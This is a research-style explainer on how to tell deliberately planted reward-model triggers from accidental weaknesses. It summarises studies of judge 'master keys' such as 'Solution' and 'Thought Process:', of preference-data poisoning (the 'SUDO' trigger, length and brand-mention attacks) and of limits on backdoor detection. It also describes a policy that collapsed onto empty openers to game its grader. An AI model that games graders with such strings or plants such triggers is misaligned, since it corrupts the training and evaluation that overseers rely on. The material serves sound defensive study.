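# Telling planted reward-model triggers from accidental weaknesses

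## What is a reward exploit, and what would it mean to say it was planted?

A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers, since a program can grade far more responses than people can. Some reward models give high scores to short strings that contain no answer. Ordinary training can leave such a weakness by accident, or someone can plant it by tampering with the training. The two can look alike from the outside.

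Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a case when a training run went wrong. They were training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions, with a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the grader. The grader read the question, a reference answer and the response, and wrote YES or NO. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered about 94% of them with only "Thought Process:". The grader accepted about 90% of these empty responses. It also accepted the word "Solution" as a response to a large share of questions.

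Nothing in the episode suggests sabotage, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a weakness of ordinary models. They hypothesize that a large grader may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution, neglecting the response it is supposed to grade. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt made the grader accept far fewer empty responses. The hypothesis would explain why the grader accepts the word, but not how the grader came to work that way, which an investigator who suspected tampering would still want to know.

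A reward exploit is an input pattern that gets a score its content does not deserve, whatever its origin. The word "Solution" is an example of what Zhao and colleagues call master keys, which nobody planted and which work across many questions. A planted trigger changes the score because someone deliberately altered training to make it do so.

### How a model learns to score

The standard reward model outputs a single number. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, build theirs in the usual way, by adding a small layer on top of a language model that turns its internal state into a score. The training data consist of preference comparisons, each with a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out in its standard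 form, turns the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers the chosen one:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training tries to reduce the loss on each comparison, which is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Each comparison pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength that depends on 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. So the comparisons that contradict the model's current scores change it most.

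The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't fix any response's absolute score. It also doesn't directly constrain scores for kinds of response absent from the data. If no annotator compared a bare "Solution" with a real answer, the score for "Solution" is a side effect of the rest of training.

A reward model can also learn to give a phrase its own score. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good responses in which only one response contains the phrase, and they choose that response in a share p of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when the phrase adds a bonus b such that σ(b) = p, or b = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.655 the bonus is about 0.64, and for p = 0.99 it is about 4.6. This is a simplification, since real responses differ in many ways at once, but in this case the bonus depends only on p, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

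A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade responses in words. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that assess one response at a time from those that compare two or rank a longer list. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, judged one response at a time, and each YES became a reward of 1 and each NO a reward of 0. A general-purpose model like this one gets its grading task from the prompt, with no further training. Other developers fine-tune a judge on examples labelled with the correct verdict, and the loss is −log of the probability that the judge gives to that verdict. An investigator looking for the cause of a general-purpose judge's weakness has no compact set of comparisons to search, and the cause could lie anywhere in an enormous body of training text.

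Either kind of scorer can then train a policy, the model that learns to earn high scores. The policy writes responses, the scorer scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version, which adds a penalty when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and a policy can raise the proxy without getting any better at the task. In Zhao and colleagues' run, a real attempt at a hard question earned a reward only when it was right, while "Thought Process:" earned one nearly every time, so the algorithm shifted the policy towards the empty opener.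 The run collapsed even though it had a drift penalty. The algorithm can reinforce only what the policy already writes occasionally, so a policy can find a common opener far more easily than a random code word.

### Where an exploit can come from

Suspicion of planting usually falls first on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make a model misbehave. Rando and Tramèr studied a malicious annotator who ends harmful prompts with a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. They simulated this on a public preference dataset by adding the word to some of the prompts and swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The resulting reward model tended to reverse its ranking when the word appeared and kept its accuracy elsewhere. Rando and Tramèr's trigger is in the prompt. *BadJudge* (Tong,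 Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the "Solution" case, because it trained judges to give top marks to responses that contain a rare token such as "cf".

Honest data can have a similar effect. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which deals with models of program code, uses the term "natural backdoor" for trigger-like behaviour in a model that its developers trained normally on clean data. The triggers come from features of the data that happen to occur with a particular output. Preference data contain many such regularities. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the simplified calculation above, that gives formatting a bonus of 0.64. This bonus is small, but it is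 enough to make the model always prefer the formatted response when the two are otherwise equal, even though annotators chose formatted responses only about two-thirds of the time.

People largely share the preference for formatting, so jargon is the more worrying case. Annotators had chosen the jargon-laden response only 54.4% of the time, yet on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues disagreed with human raters more often than they agreed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects similar evidence that preference data slightly favour longer answers and that RLHF makes this bias much stronger.

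A weakness may also predate the comparisons, because developers build a reward model on a base model, a language model that already has associations of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible response and found that reward models built on Llama differ systematically from those built on Gemma. It traced the differences to the probabilities the base models assign to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

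A weakness could also come from other models that helped to make the data. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models favour the style of certain model families, whose outputs dominate open preference collections. Labels are less certain to pass on a weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that its developers had fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that accepted "Solution". The teacher's false positive rate, the share of worthless responses it accepted, averaged 66.8%. The student's was 1.1%, below even its base model's 12.6%. A plausible reason is that the 160,000 responses were ordinary attempts at an answer, which the teacher grades well, so the labels showed little of its weakness. An investigator who finds a vulnerable teacher has found a possible source, but still needs to show that the student inherited the weakness.

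Finally, someone may plant an exploit without tampering with the data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made a language model produce a chosen output by altering about 0.0002% of its parameters after training. The experiment did not involve a reward model, but a reward model is also a file of weights, and a developer who downloads one from a public repository gets any edits made to it.

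### Cause and intent

To say that an exploit was planted is to claim that certain training examples, or a certain edit, gave the string its score, and that somebody arranged this on purpose. There can be excellent evidence for the first claim, about the model, even when there is none for the second, about a person.

Suppose a hurried annotator picks whichever response opens with a tidy heading. Among otherwise equal comparisons where only one response contains "Solution", p might rise to 0.95, which would raise the bonus to about 2.9. A saboteur who made the same choices would produce the same p and bonus. If both labelled the same comparisons, their datasets would be identical, and no examination of the model could show which of them had labelled the data.

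Another reason wrong labels are a poor guide to malice is that a saboteur may not need any. In the weakest attack that Tong and colleagues consider, the attacker controls neither the labels nor which texts enter the training set. The attacker writes good responses that contain the trigger and posts them where a web crawler may collect them. Annotators then correctly give them high marks. The researchers imitated this by inserting the trigger only into examples that already had the top score, so an audit for false labels would not have flagged any of them. The judge's scores for triggered responses still went up.

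So establishing intent requires evidence about who supplied the examples, what they knew about the pipeline, and whether they gained from the result. Using an exploit is weak evidence by itself of having planted it, since anyone who has read Zhao and colleagues can send the word "Solution" to a judge model.

### What an investigator can see

An investigator's access to the suspect model, the one in which the exploit was found, determines which of these claims they can test. Each level of access in the table includes the levels above it.

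| Access | What it adds | Questions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Submitting inputs and reading the scores or verdicts | On which prompts does the string work? Do close variants work? Does it work on other reward models? |
| Weights | Inspecting internal features, comparing the file with the base model or a trusted copy | What in the model responds to the string? Was the weakness already in the base model? Has someone edited the weights? |
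| Training data | Counting the string in chosen and rejected responses, tracing influence, retraining without suspect examples | Which examples gave the string its score? |
| Full pipeline records | Contributor accounts, dates, training logs, file fingerprints | Who supplied those examples? Did the deployed weights really come out of the logged run? |

Scores alone may not show whether an exploit was planted. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a planted phrase leaves a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so a tester would have to guess it. An investigator who already has a working string doesn't need to guess that one, but still faces a harder problem. Poisoned comparisons and a regularity in honest data can produce the same scores on every test the investigator thinks to run.

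A more direct approach uses the training data. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models using a small test set built for the purpose. For instance, a set that favours concise responses helps identify the comparisons that taught the model to score long ones highly. One could presumably build a similar set around "Solution". This would produce a list of comparisons, but identifying the people behind them would require the pipeline records.

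In the opening case, an outsider can get only as far as the second row, because anyone can download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but its developer, Alibaba, has not published the training data. With a proprietary judge such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also accepts some of the master keys, an outsider sees only the verdicts.

### Weighing a finding

Most findings will be possible under more than one explanation, so the useful question is how much they favour one over another. The likelihood ratio measures this:

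likelihood ratio = P(finding if the exploit was planted) / P(finding if it arose by accident).

Suppose the string fails on every reference model, meaning every other reward model that the investigator tries and believes to be unpoisoned. If 80% of planted triggers and 20% of accidental exploits would fail this way, the likelihood ratio is 4. If only one exploit in a hundred is planted, the finding raises the odds that this one was planted from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. An accident is still far more likely. A finding that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A high score alone has a ratio close to 1.

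These figures are invented, and the denominator is hard to estimate because "accident" covers several different histories. An exploit that comes from a weakness in an unusual base model would also tend to fail on reference models with other bases, while one that comes from a habit common to annotators everywhere would tend to work on them. Estimating real ratios would require collections of exploits of known origin.

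No published study appears to have taken a reward model with an exploit of undisclosed origin and determined whether someone had planted it. The surrounding field is also young, and Tong and colleagues describe their 2025 work as the first formal study of backdoors in judges. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of judges and kept 45, but none of their categories concerns finding out where a weakness came from.

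The closest work on reward models is *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which compares how a planted trigger and two kinds of unplanted weakness affect the model's internal features. But the researchers already know the trigger, and their detector flags inputs that disrupt the model's ranking without determining how the weakness arose. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate planted triggers from strings that competition entrants found by search, but in language models already known to be poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces bad code completions back to the training examples responsible, but it assumes a backdoor and sets aside other causes, such as unbalanced data.

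## What do accidental and planted exploits look like when their origin is known?

There are two rough collections of exploits whose origin is known. The accidental ones are the master keys, which Zhao and colleagues tested on ten existing judges. The planted ones come from reward models that researchers poisoned to study the result. Neither collection is a representative sample. The first master keys came out of a training run, so they are strings that a policy writes anyway, and researchers tend to pick triggers that are easy to plant and measure. These cases can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they do show which traits appear in both accidental and planted exploits.

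Nobody has proved that the master keys are accidents, because most of the developers have not published their training data. The best argument that they are accidents is that the same strings fool models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A saboteur would have had to plant them at all four companies, or in the web text that the companies share.

### The master keys

Besides "Thought Process:", the policy from the collapsed run wrote "Let's solve this problem step by step." in 3% of its responses, and most of the rest were similar openers. Zhao and colleagues then put together ten test strings. Four contain no words (a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon), three are English openers ("Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution"), and three are the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

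The judge saw a question, the correct reference answer and one string as the entire response. The questions came from five benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 high-school problems), AIME (933 olympiad-level problems) and two broader sets, Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000). The general-purpose judges all had the same prompt, with the instruction to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES they gave went against that instruction.

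| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
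| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

The last column shows each judge's agreement with human graders on 500 real responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Qwen2.5-72B's judgments match the human graders' almost as well as GPT-4o's do, but it accepts master keys more than four times as often. A developer who checked these two judges only on ordinary responses would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

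A verifier with a low average can also be easy to fool with particular inputs. General-Verifier, which its developers fine-tuned for checking answers, averages 9.7%, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5% of the time. It accepted "Solution" only 0.1% of the time and never accepted a full stop. Although nothing suggests that anyone planted this weakness, an investigator who saw only these results would find that one phrase works and a similar one fails, as most people would expect of a planted trigger.

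Results also depend on the kind of question. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 28.2% on AIME and 0.7% on Multi-subject RLVR, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on the much easier GSM8K. An investigator who tries a string on only one benchmark could therefore conclude that it works nearly everywhere or hardly at all, and should test several before calling an exploit broad or narrow.

### What changes an accidental exploit

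The false positive rate varies with model size, but not steadily. Zhao and colleagues tested the strings on the whole Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its agreement with people was only 0.10, so it was barely grading. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The researchers guess at what happens at each stage. The smallest model might reject anything that doesn't look like the reference answer. The next two might detect a rough similarity in meaning without checking it, the middle two might compare the answers properly, and the largest might solve the question themselves. The researchers tested only part of this and leave the mechanism to future work. Whatever the cause, models from the same developer and family differ enormously in how vulnerable they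 are. If an exploit works on a 72-billion-parameter judge but fails on a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, that is only weak evidence of tampering.

The partial test was to take the question out of the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Average false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B changed as follows:

| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
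| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The first four rows fit the hypothesis well. NaturalReasoning doesn't, since the judge still accepted half of the empty responses even when it had no question to solve. Either the judge has a second weakness on that benchmark, or the reference answer, which is often long there, gives it enough information without the question.

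The same experiment could be useful on a suspect model. If someone had trained a judge to answer YES to a particular string, one might expect the string to keep working without the question, because the judge learned to link the string itself to the verdict. But nobody has measured this, and removing the question could also weaken a planted trigger, because the prompt would no longer resemble the poisoned examples. Until someone does, a large drop when the question is removed is only modest evidence for an accident.

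Asking the judge to reason first has less predictable effects. Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts. This raised the average rate from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, but cut it from 51.4% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B on Multi-subject RLVR. In each comparison, the weights and strings stayed the same. An investigator who can't reproduce a reported exploit should first check whether the wording of the grading prompt and the number of verdicts per response match the original test.

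All of these rates describe fairly old judges. The newest is the May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and its successors could do better or worse. At the top of the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges did worse, while a small amount of targeted fine-tuning brought the rates of the researchers' own judges close to zero. In April 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues still described dedicated studies of judges' adversarial weaknesses as scarce. Anyone who relies on a current judge would do best to run the ten strings on it, which takes little effort.

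### Reward models that barely use the question

The judges above write their verdicts in words, whereas most poisoning experiments use reward models that output a number. To compare accidental and planted exploits fairly, we would want to know what accidental weaknesses look like in reward models that output a number.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests for an accidental weakness using pairs of instructions that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks for those in additive models. Given the first instruction, a reward model passes if it scores the right answer to that instruction above the right answer to the second. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B and trained in the standard way on preference comparisons passed 53.6%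 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. When the answer stayed the same and the instruction changed, they scored 49.4%.

These were fairly small models from 2023, and the instruction pairs were deliberately hard. But the result helps explain why an accidental exploit can work on so many questions. If the score depends little on the question, a feature that raises the score of one response will raise scores on almost any question. An exploit that works across thousands of unrelated prompts can therefore come from ordinary training, even though it may look as if someone designed it to work everywhere.

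### Triggers in the prompt

The best-known planted trigger, the "SUDO" of Rando and Tramèr, comes at the end of the prompt. Write h for a harmless response and m for a harmful one. For a prompt p, the reversal that a successful attack produces in a reward model r is:

r(p, h) > r(p, m)

r(p + SUDO, h) < r(p + SUDO, m)

Neither inequality requires a high score. The two responses in a preference comparison share a prompt, so if the model simply gave a bonus b to every response that follows "SUDO", the bonus would cancel:

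(r(p, h) + b) − (r(p, m) + b) = r(p, h) − r(p, m)

Such a bonus can't reduce the training loss, so the poisoned comparisons train the model to reverse its ranking instead. An investigator who checks only whether a string raises scores could therefore miss this trigger. The right test is whether adding the string changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

Rando and Tramèr ran this test on about 2,200 pairs, counting how often the harmless response won. For their 7-billion-parameter reward model the results were:

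| Share of training comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with "SUDO" added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212), the model already did worse than guessing when the trigger was present. At 5%, it preferred the harmful response in about seven pairs out of ten. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a model can test well despite a planted trigger, as it can with the master keys. In the control (first row), "SUDO" had almost no effect on the unpoisoned model, which shows that the weakness came from the altered data.

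Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of five question marks, worked about as well as the original word, so a planted trigger need not look like a password.

Getting the trigger into the policy was harder. With one pass of reinforcement learning, the attack needed about 5% of the comparisons, though 3% was enough with a second pass or when the attacker targeted a single topic. A developer could therefore have a reward model with a working trigger and a policy that shows no sign of it. A policy writes responses, not prompts, so it can't find a prompt trigger by trial and error. If researchers discover a weakness because a policy began to exploit it, as Zhao and colleagues did, the pattern must be in the response.

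A trigger can also be an ordinary word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) poisoned a safety dataset so that the policy would write longer answers to questions that begin with "How". Many services charge by length, so longer answers cost more. The imagined attacker is an annotator who can reverse labels but can't edit text. This annotator reverses the labels on 5% of the comparisons, chosen to favour length while doing little damage to the safety rankings. On questions with "How", the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer response rose from 32.9% to 64.8%. On other questions it barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%.

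This attack can be detected by separating results by question type, although there is no odd string to find. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on the "How" questions and stayed at about 70% on the others, so an overall accuracy figure would understate the damage. A planted effect can also spread beyond its trigger. After reinforcement learning, the policy gave longer answers than a clean one to 70% of the "How" questions, but also to 54% of the rest, and its average answer to the rest grew from about 62 tokens to 71.

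An investigator could also easily find an innocent explanation for this attack. People who ask how to do something often want several steps, so annotators could reasonably prefer longer answers to "how" questions. The unpoisoned model had learned to prefer shorter ones, presumably because long answers to such questions in a safety dataset are often harmful instructions. An investigator would need to know this about the data to find a preference for long answers strange.

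### Triggers in the response

Master keys are responses, so the planted cases most like them are those where the rewarded pattern is also in the response. One example is the judges that Tong and colleagues trained to reward "cf". In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks. The resulting policy's responses contained exclamation marks at a rate of 76.3%, against 1.7% for a policy trained on clean data. They also planted a general preference for length, with no trigger word, and the policy wrote longer answers than the clean one to 73% of prompts. Clean preference data often produce a preference for long answers too, so an investigator who found only that preference would learn very little about its origin.

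In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted an exploit for an imagined attacker who wants the policy to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, in a favourable or an unfavourable light. They used a language model, PaLM 2, to work the mention into good replies while otherwise staying close to the original. They then added comparisons to two public datasets. In some, the rewritten reply beat a bad one, and others taught the reward model to give a lower score to the opposite sentiment. The additions came to 1% of the data in a dataset drawn from votes on Reddit and 4.6% in a dataset of conversations with an assistant.

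The bonus formula from the previous section, b = log(p / (1 − p)), roughly explains why 1% is enough. Suppose a name appears in only one of the two responses in 100 clean comparisons, and annotators choose that response half the time. If an attacker adds 2,000 comparisons in which the response with the name always wins, p becomes 2,050/2,100 and the bonus rises from 0 to about 3.7. If the pattern is instead something common, such as list formatting, with 100,000 clean comparisons split evenly, the same 2,000 additions give a bonus of only 0.04. These figures are invented, but they show that the bonus depends on the attacker's share of the comparisons that contain the pattern, which can be large even when the attacker's share of the whole dataset is tiny.

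For favourable mentions, the reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues behaved as follows on average:

| Test | Assistant data, clean | Assistant data, poisoned | Reddit data, clean | Reddit data, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks ordinary pairs correctly | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Prefers the planted reply to the original good reply | 30.5% | 95.2% | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Prefers a favourable mention to an unfavourable one | 64.4% | 95.5% | 46.5% | 91.4% |

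The second test easily separates the clean and poisoned models on the assistant data. The separation is less clear on the Reddit data, because the clean model already preferred the planted reply in 62.1% of pairs. It also preferred replies with unfavourable mentions, in 67.4% of pairs, so it can't have been responding to praise for a company. Perhaps PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than the average Reddit user. Whatever the reason, the poisoned model partly rewarded something that an unpoisoned model also rewards, so an investigator would be wrong to attribute the whole preference to the attacker.

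The third test is more informative because both replies come from PaLM 2 and mention the same name, which leaves sentiment as the main difference. The clean Reddit model showed almost no preference, while the poisoned one chose the favourable mention nine times out of ten. An investigator should be able to use the same approach on an exploit of unknown origin, varying one property of a response at a time to find which one the score follows. This identifies what the model rewards, but not whether an attacker planted that preference. The clean assistant model had a milder version of the same preference with no attacker involved, choosing the favourable mention 64.4% of the time.

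The planted patterns also spread through the policy's responses, much as in the collapsed run. Baumgärtner and colleagues had the policy write 32 responses to each prompt, trained it on the highest-scoring one and repeated this three times. The top response then contained the planted praise for at least 95% of test prompts, for all six names on the assistant data and four of the six on the Reddit data. The praise appeared even when the prompt was unrelated to the name. Collapse onto one pattern shows that the reward model scores that pattern too highly, but it happens with both accidental and planted exploits.

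The poisoned replies were also in the data that first taught the policy to respond, which helped the attack. The attack succeeded whenever the policy already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses before training with the reward model began. So if a policy converges on a rare phrase that it would rarely have produced unprompted, its earlier training data is worth checking too.

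### How far the comparison goes

Even the response-side cases are imperfect matches for "Solution". A master key is the whole response, while the planted mentions, exclamation marks and extra length appear in responses that also have real content. Most of the planted cases involve reward models that output a number and receive no reference answer, while all of the master-key measurements involve judges that write a verdict and do receive one. If a planted trigger and a master key test differently, the difference may come from the kind of model or the missing content rather than from the planting. A fairer experiment would plant an opener in one copy of a judge and compare it with a master key in an untouched copy.

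With those limits, the known cases compare as follows.

| Trait | Known accidental exploits | Known planted exploits | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pattern is | The response, usually all of it | The prompt ("SUDO", "How") or part of a full response | Partly. A pattern that works only in the prompt can't be a master key, but planted patterns occur in responses too |
| What it looks like | Punctuation, blank space, common openers | A code word, a dollar sign, "How", company names, exclamation marks | Poorly |
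| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Often high | Almost unchanged | No |
| Precision | Usually a family of similar strings, but General-Verifier accepts one opener and rejects another | Mostly confined to the trigger, with some leakage in the "How" attack | Poorly |
| Effect on unpoisoned models | The same strings fool models from several developers | "SUDO" has none, but planted replies already appealed to clean models trained on Reddit data | Often, with exceptions |
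| Effect on the policy | Collapse onto empty openers | Planted praise in nearly every top response, or no visible effect at low poisoning rates | No |
| Effect of removing the question | A large drop on four benchmarks out of five | Not measured | Unknown |

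## Can a planted trigger always be told from a natural weakness in principle?

None of the traits in that comparison separates every known planted trigger from every known accident. A better test might exist, but an investigator who has only the training data and the model can't always tell the two apart without assuming something about what honest data look like or how attackers behave. These limits also depend on whether the attacker only altered some of the data or ran the training.

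### A planted pattern is also a feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers, where a planted trigger and the behaviour it sets off are usually called a "backdoor". In the paper's setup, an attacker starts with a clean training set S, chooses a subset S_P containing at most a fraction α of the examples, and applies a trigger function τ to each example in S_P. For instance, τ might paste a red square onto a picture and change its label to "dog". The developer then trains a model on τ(S_P) together with the unaltered remainder, S_C.

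The attack has to be effective, so that adding the trigger to a new picture produces the attacker's label. It also has to be imperceptible, so that the model does about as well on ordinary pictures as one trained on S. Neither condition depends on where the pattern came from, so a pattern that nobody planted can meet both.

The researchers give examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Yet each altered training picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which a dataset nobody had tampered with could also contain. In another example, they didn't alter the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make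 a classifier answer "tennis ball". The word "Solution" seems to affect some judges in a similar way.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without strong assumptions about the clean data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features already in the data. They support this with examples and by pointing out that natural images have no good formal description, but they do not prove it. However, it is easy to construct a case in which the claim is exactly true.

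### One dataset with two histories

Suppose a preference dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 200 of them exactly one response opens with "Solution:". Annotators chose that response 190 times.

In the innocent history, the developer bought 200 answers from a tutoring company that begins all its answers with "Solution:". The tutors write better answers than the language model that supplied the competing responses, so annotators usually prefer them. In the malicious history, the tutors' answers arrived without the opener, and someone with access to the files added it to all 200, knowing that these answers usually win. Both histories produce an identical file, in which every label is an honest judgment.

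Write D for the dataset and M for a reward model that the developer trained on it. Training depends only on the file, so M is equally probable under both histories once D is fixed. The likelihood ratio for the two together is therefore

P(D, M | planted) / P(D, M | accident) = P(D | planted) / P(D | accident).

Inspecting the model can help an investigator who doesn't have the data, but it can't add anything once the data has been fully examined. The remaining likelihood ratio between planting and accident depends on how often each produces such a data file, which the file doesn't show.

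Ruling out a supplier like the tutoring company in advance can account for nearly all of the apparent strength of the evidence for planting. Suppose the investigator believes that honest annotators choose a response with this opener 55% of the time, while an attacker would arrange for 95%. The likelihood ratio for 190 wins out of 200 is then (0.95/0.55)^190 × (0.05/0.45)^10, which is more than 10^35. But suppose the investigator allows a 1% chance that honest data would include such a supplier, whose answers also win 95% of the time. The result is then at least 1% as likely under honest data as under planting, so the ratio can't exceed 100. If one exploit in a hundred is planted, as in the earlier example, the odds of planting end up at about even.

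Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a general limit on detection. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector that has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but doesn't know the attack, some combination of clean data and attack makes it do no better than chance. If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set needed for reliable detection grows with that number, and they find universal detection feasible only for the smallest tabular datasets. A detector for a particular kind of attack may still be possible. Detection is also possible if honest collection could never have produced the attacker's examples. A random code word may come close to meeting that condition, but "Solution:" doesn't, because it could appear in honestly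 collected data.

An investigator who also knew the attacker's distribution would be much better off. In that case the lowest possible error rate is at least

1/2 − (γN/2) × TV(P₀, P_b),

where N is the number of training examples, γ is the share that the attacker replaced, and TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples (0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap). With 100 replaced examples and a distance of 0.001, even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. But that attack would also be nearly useless, because a dataset this close to a clean one produces a model that is just as close to a clean one. So an effective attack does leave a statistical difference from the data it altered. The investigator's trouble is usually not knowing what those data looked like.

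### Assuming that the strongest feature is the planted one

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one tied to the success of the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

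s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that, at the value of k where the method measures it, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in equally many examples. The trigger shouldn't work when k is 0 and should work when all the poisoned examples are present, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

To find the strongest feature without a list of candidates, the researchers trained 100,000 classifiers, typically on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They used these classifiers to estimate each training image's influence on every other image, meaning how much including it in training raised the output on the other image. Poisoned images should reinforce one another, so the method looks for a group with large mutual effects. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as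 this increases the group's total effect. It repeats this process 1,000 times for each group size, then removes the images that end up in the groups most often, usually the top 10%, before the developer retrains.

The researchers tried this on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. Some changed the labels and others left them correct. Before the defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. Afterwards it was between 83.1% and 85.1% in every case, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, did about as well on most attacks. On one attack with correct labels, though, it left accuracy on pictures with the trigger at 71.3%.

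The assumption failed in one of the eight cases. The researchers checked how well the trigger's measured strength separated poisoned images from clean ones, using a score that is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. Seven attacks scored at least 97%, but the eighth, which poisoned 5% of the images, scored 60.9%. Random halves of that dataset still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. Using random subsets of 30% instead raised the score to 99.3%.

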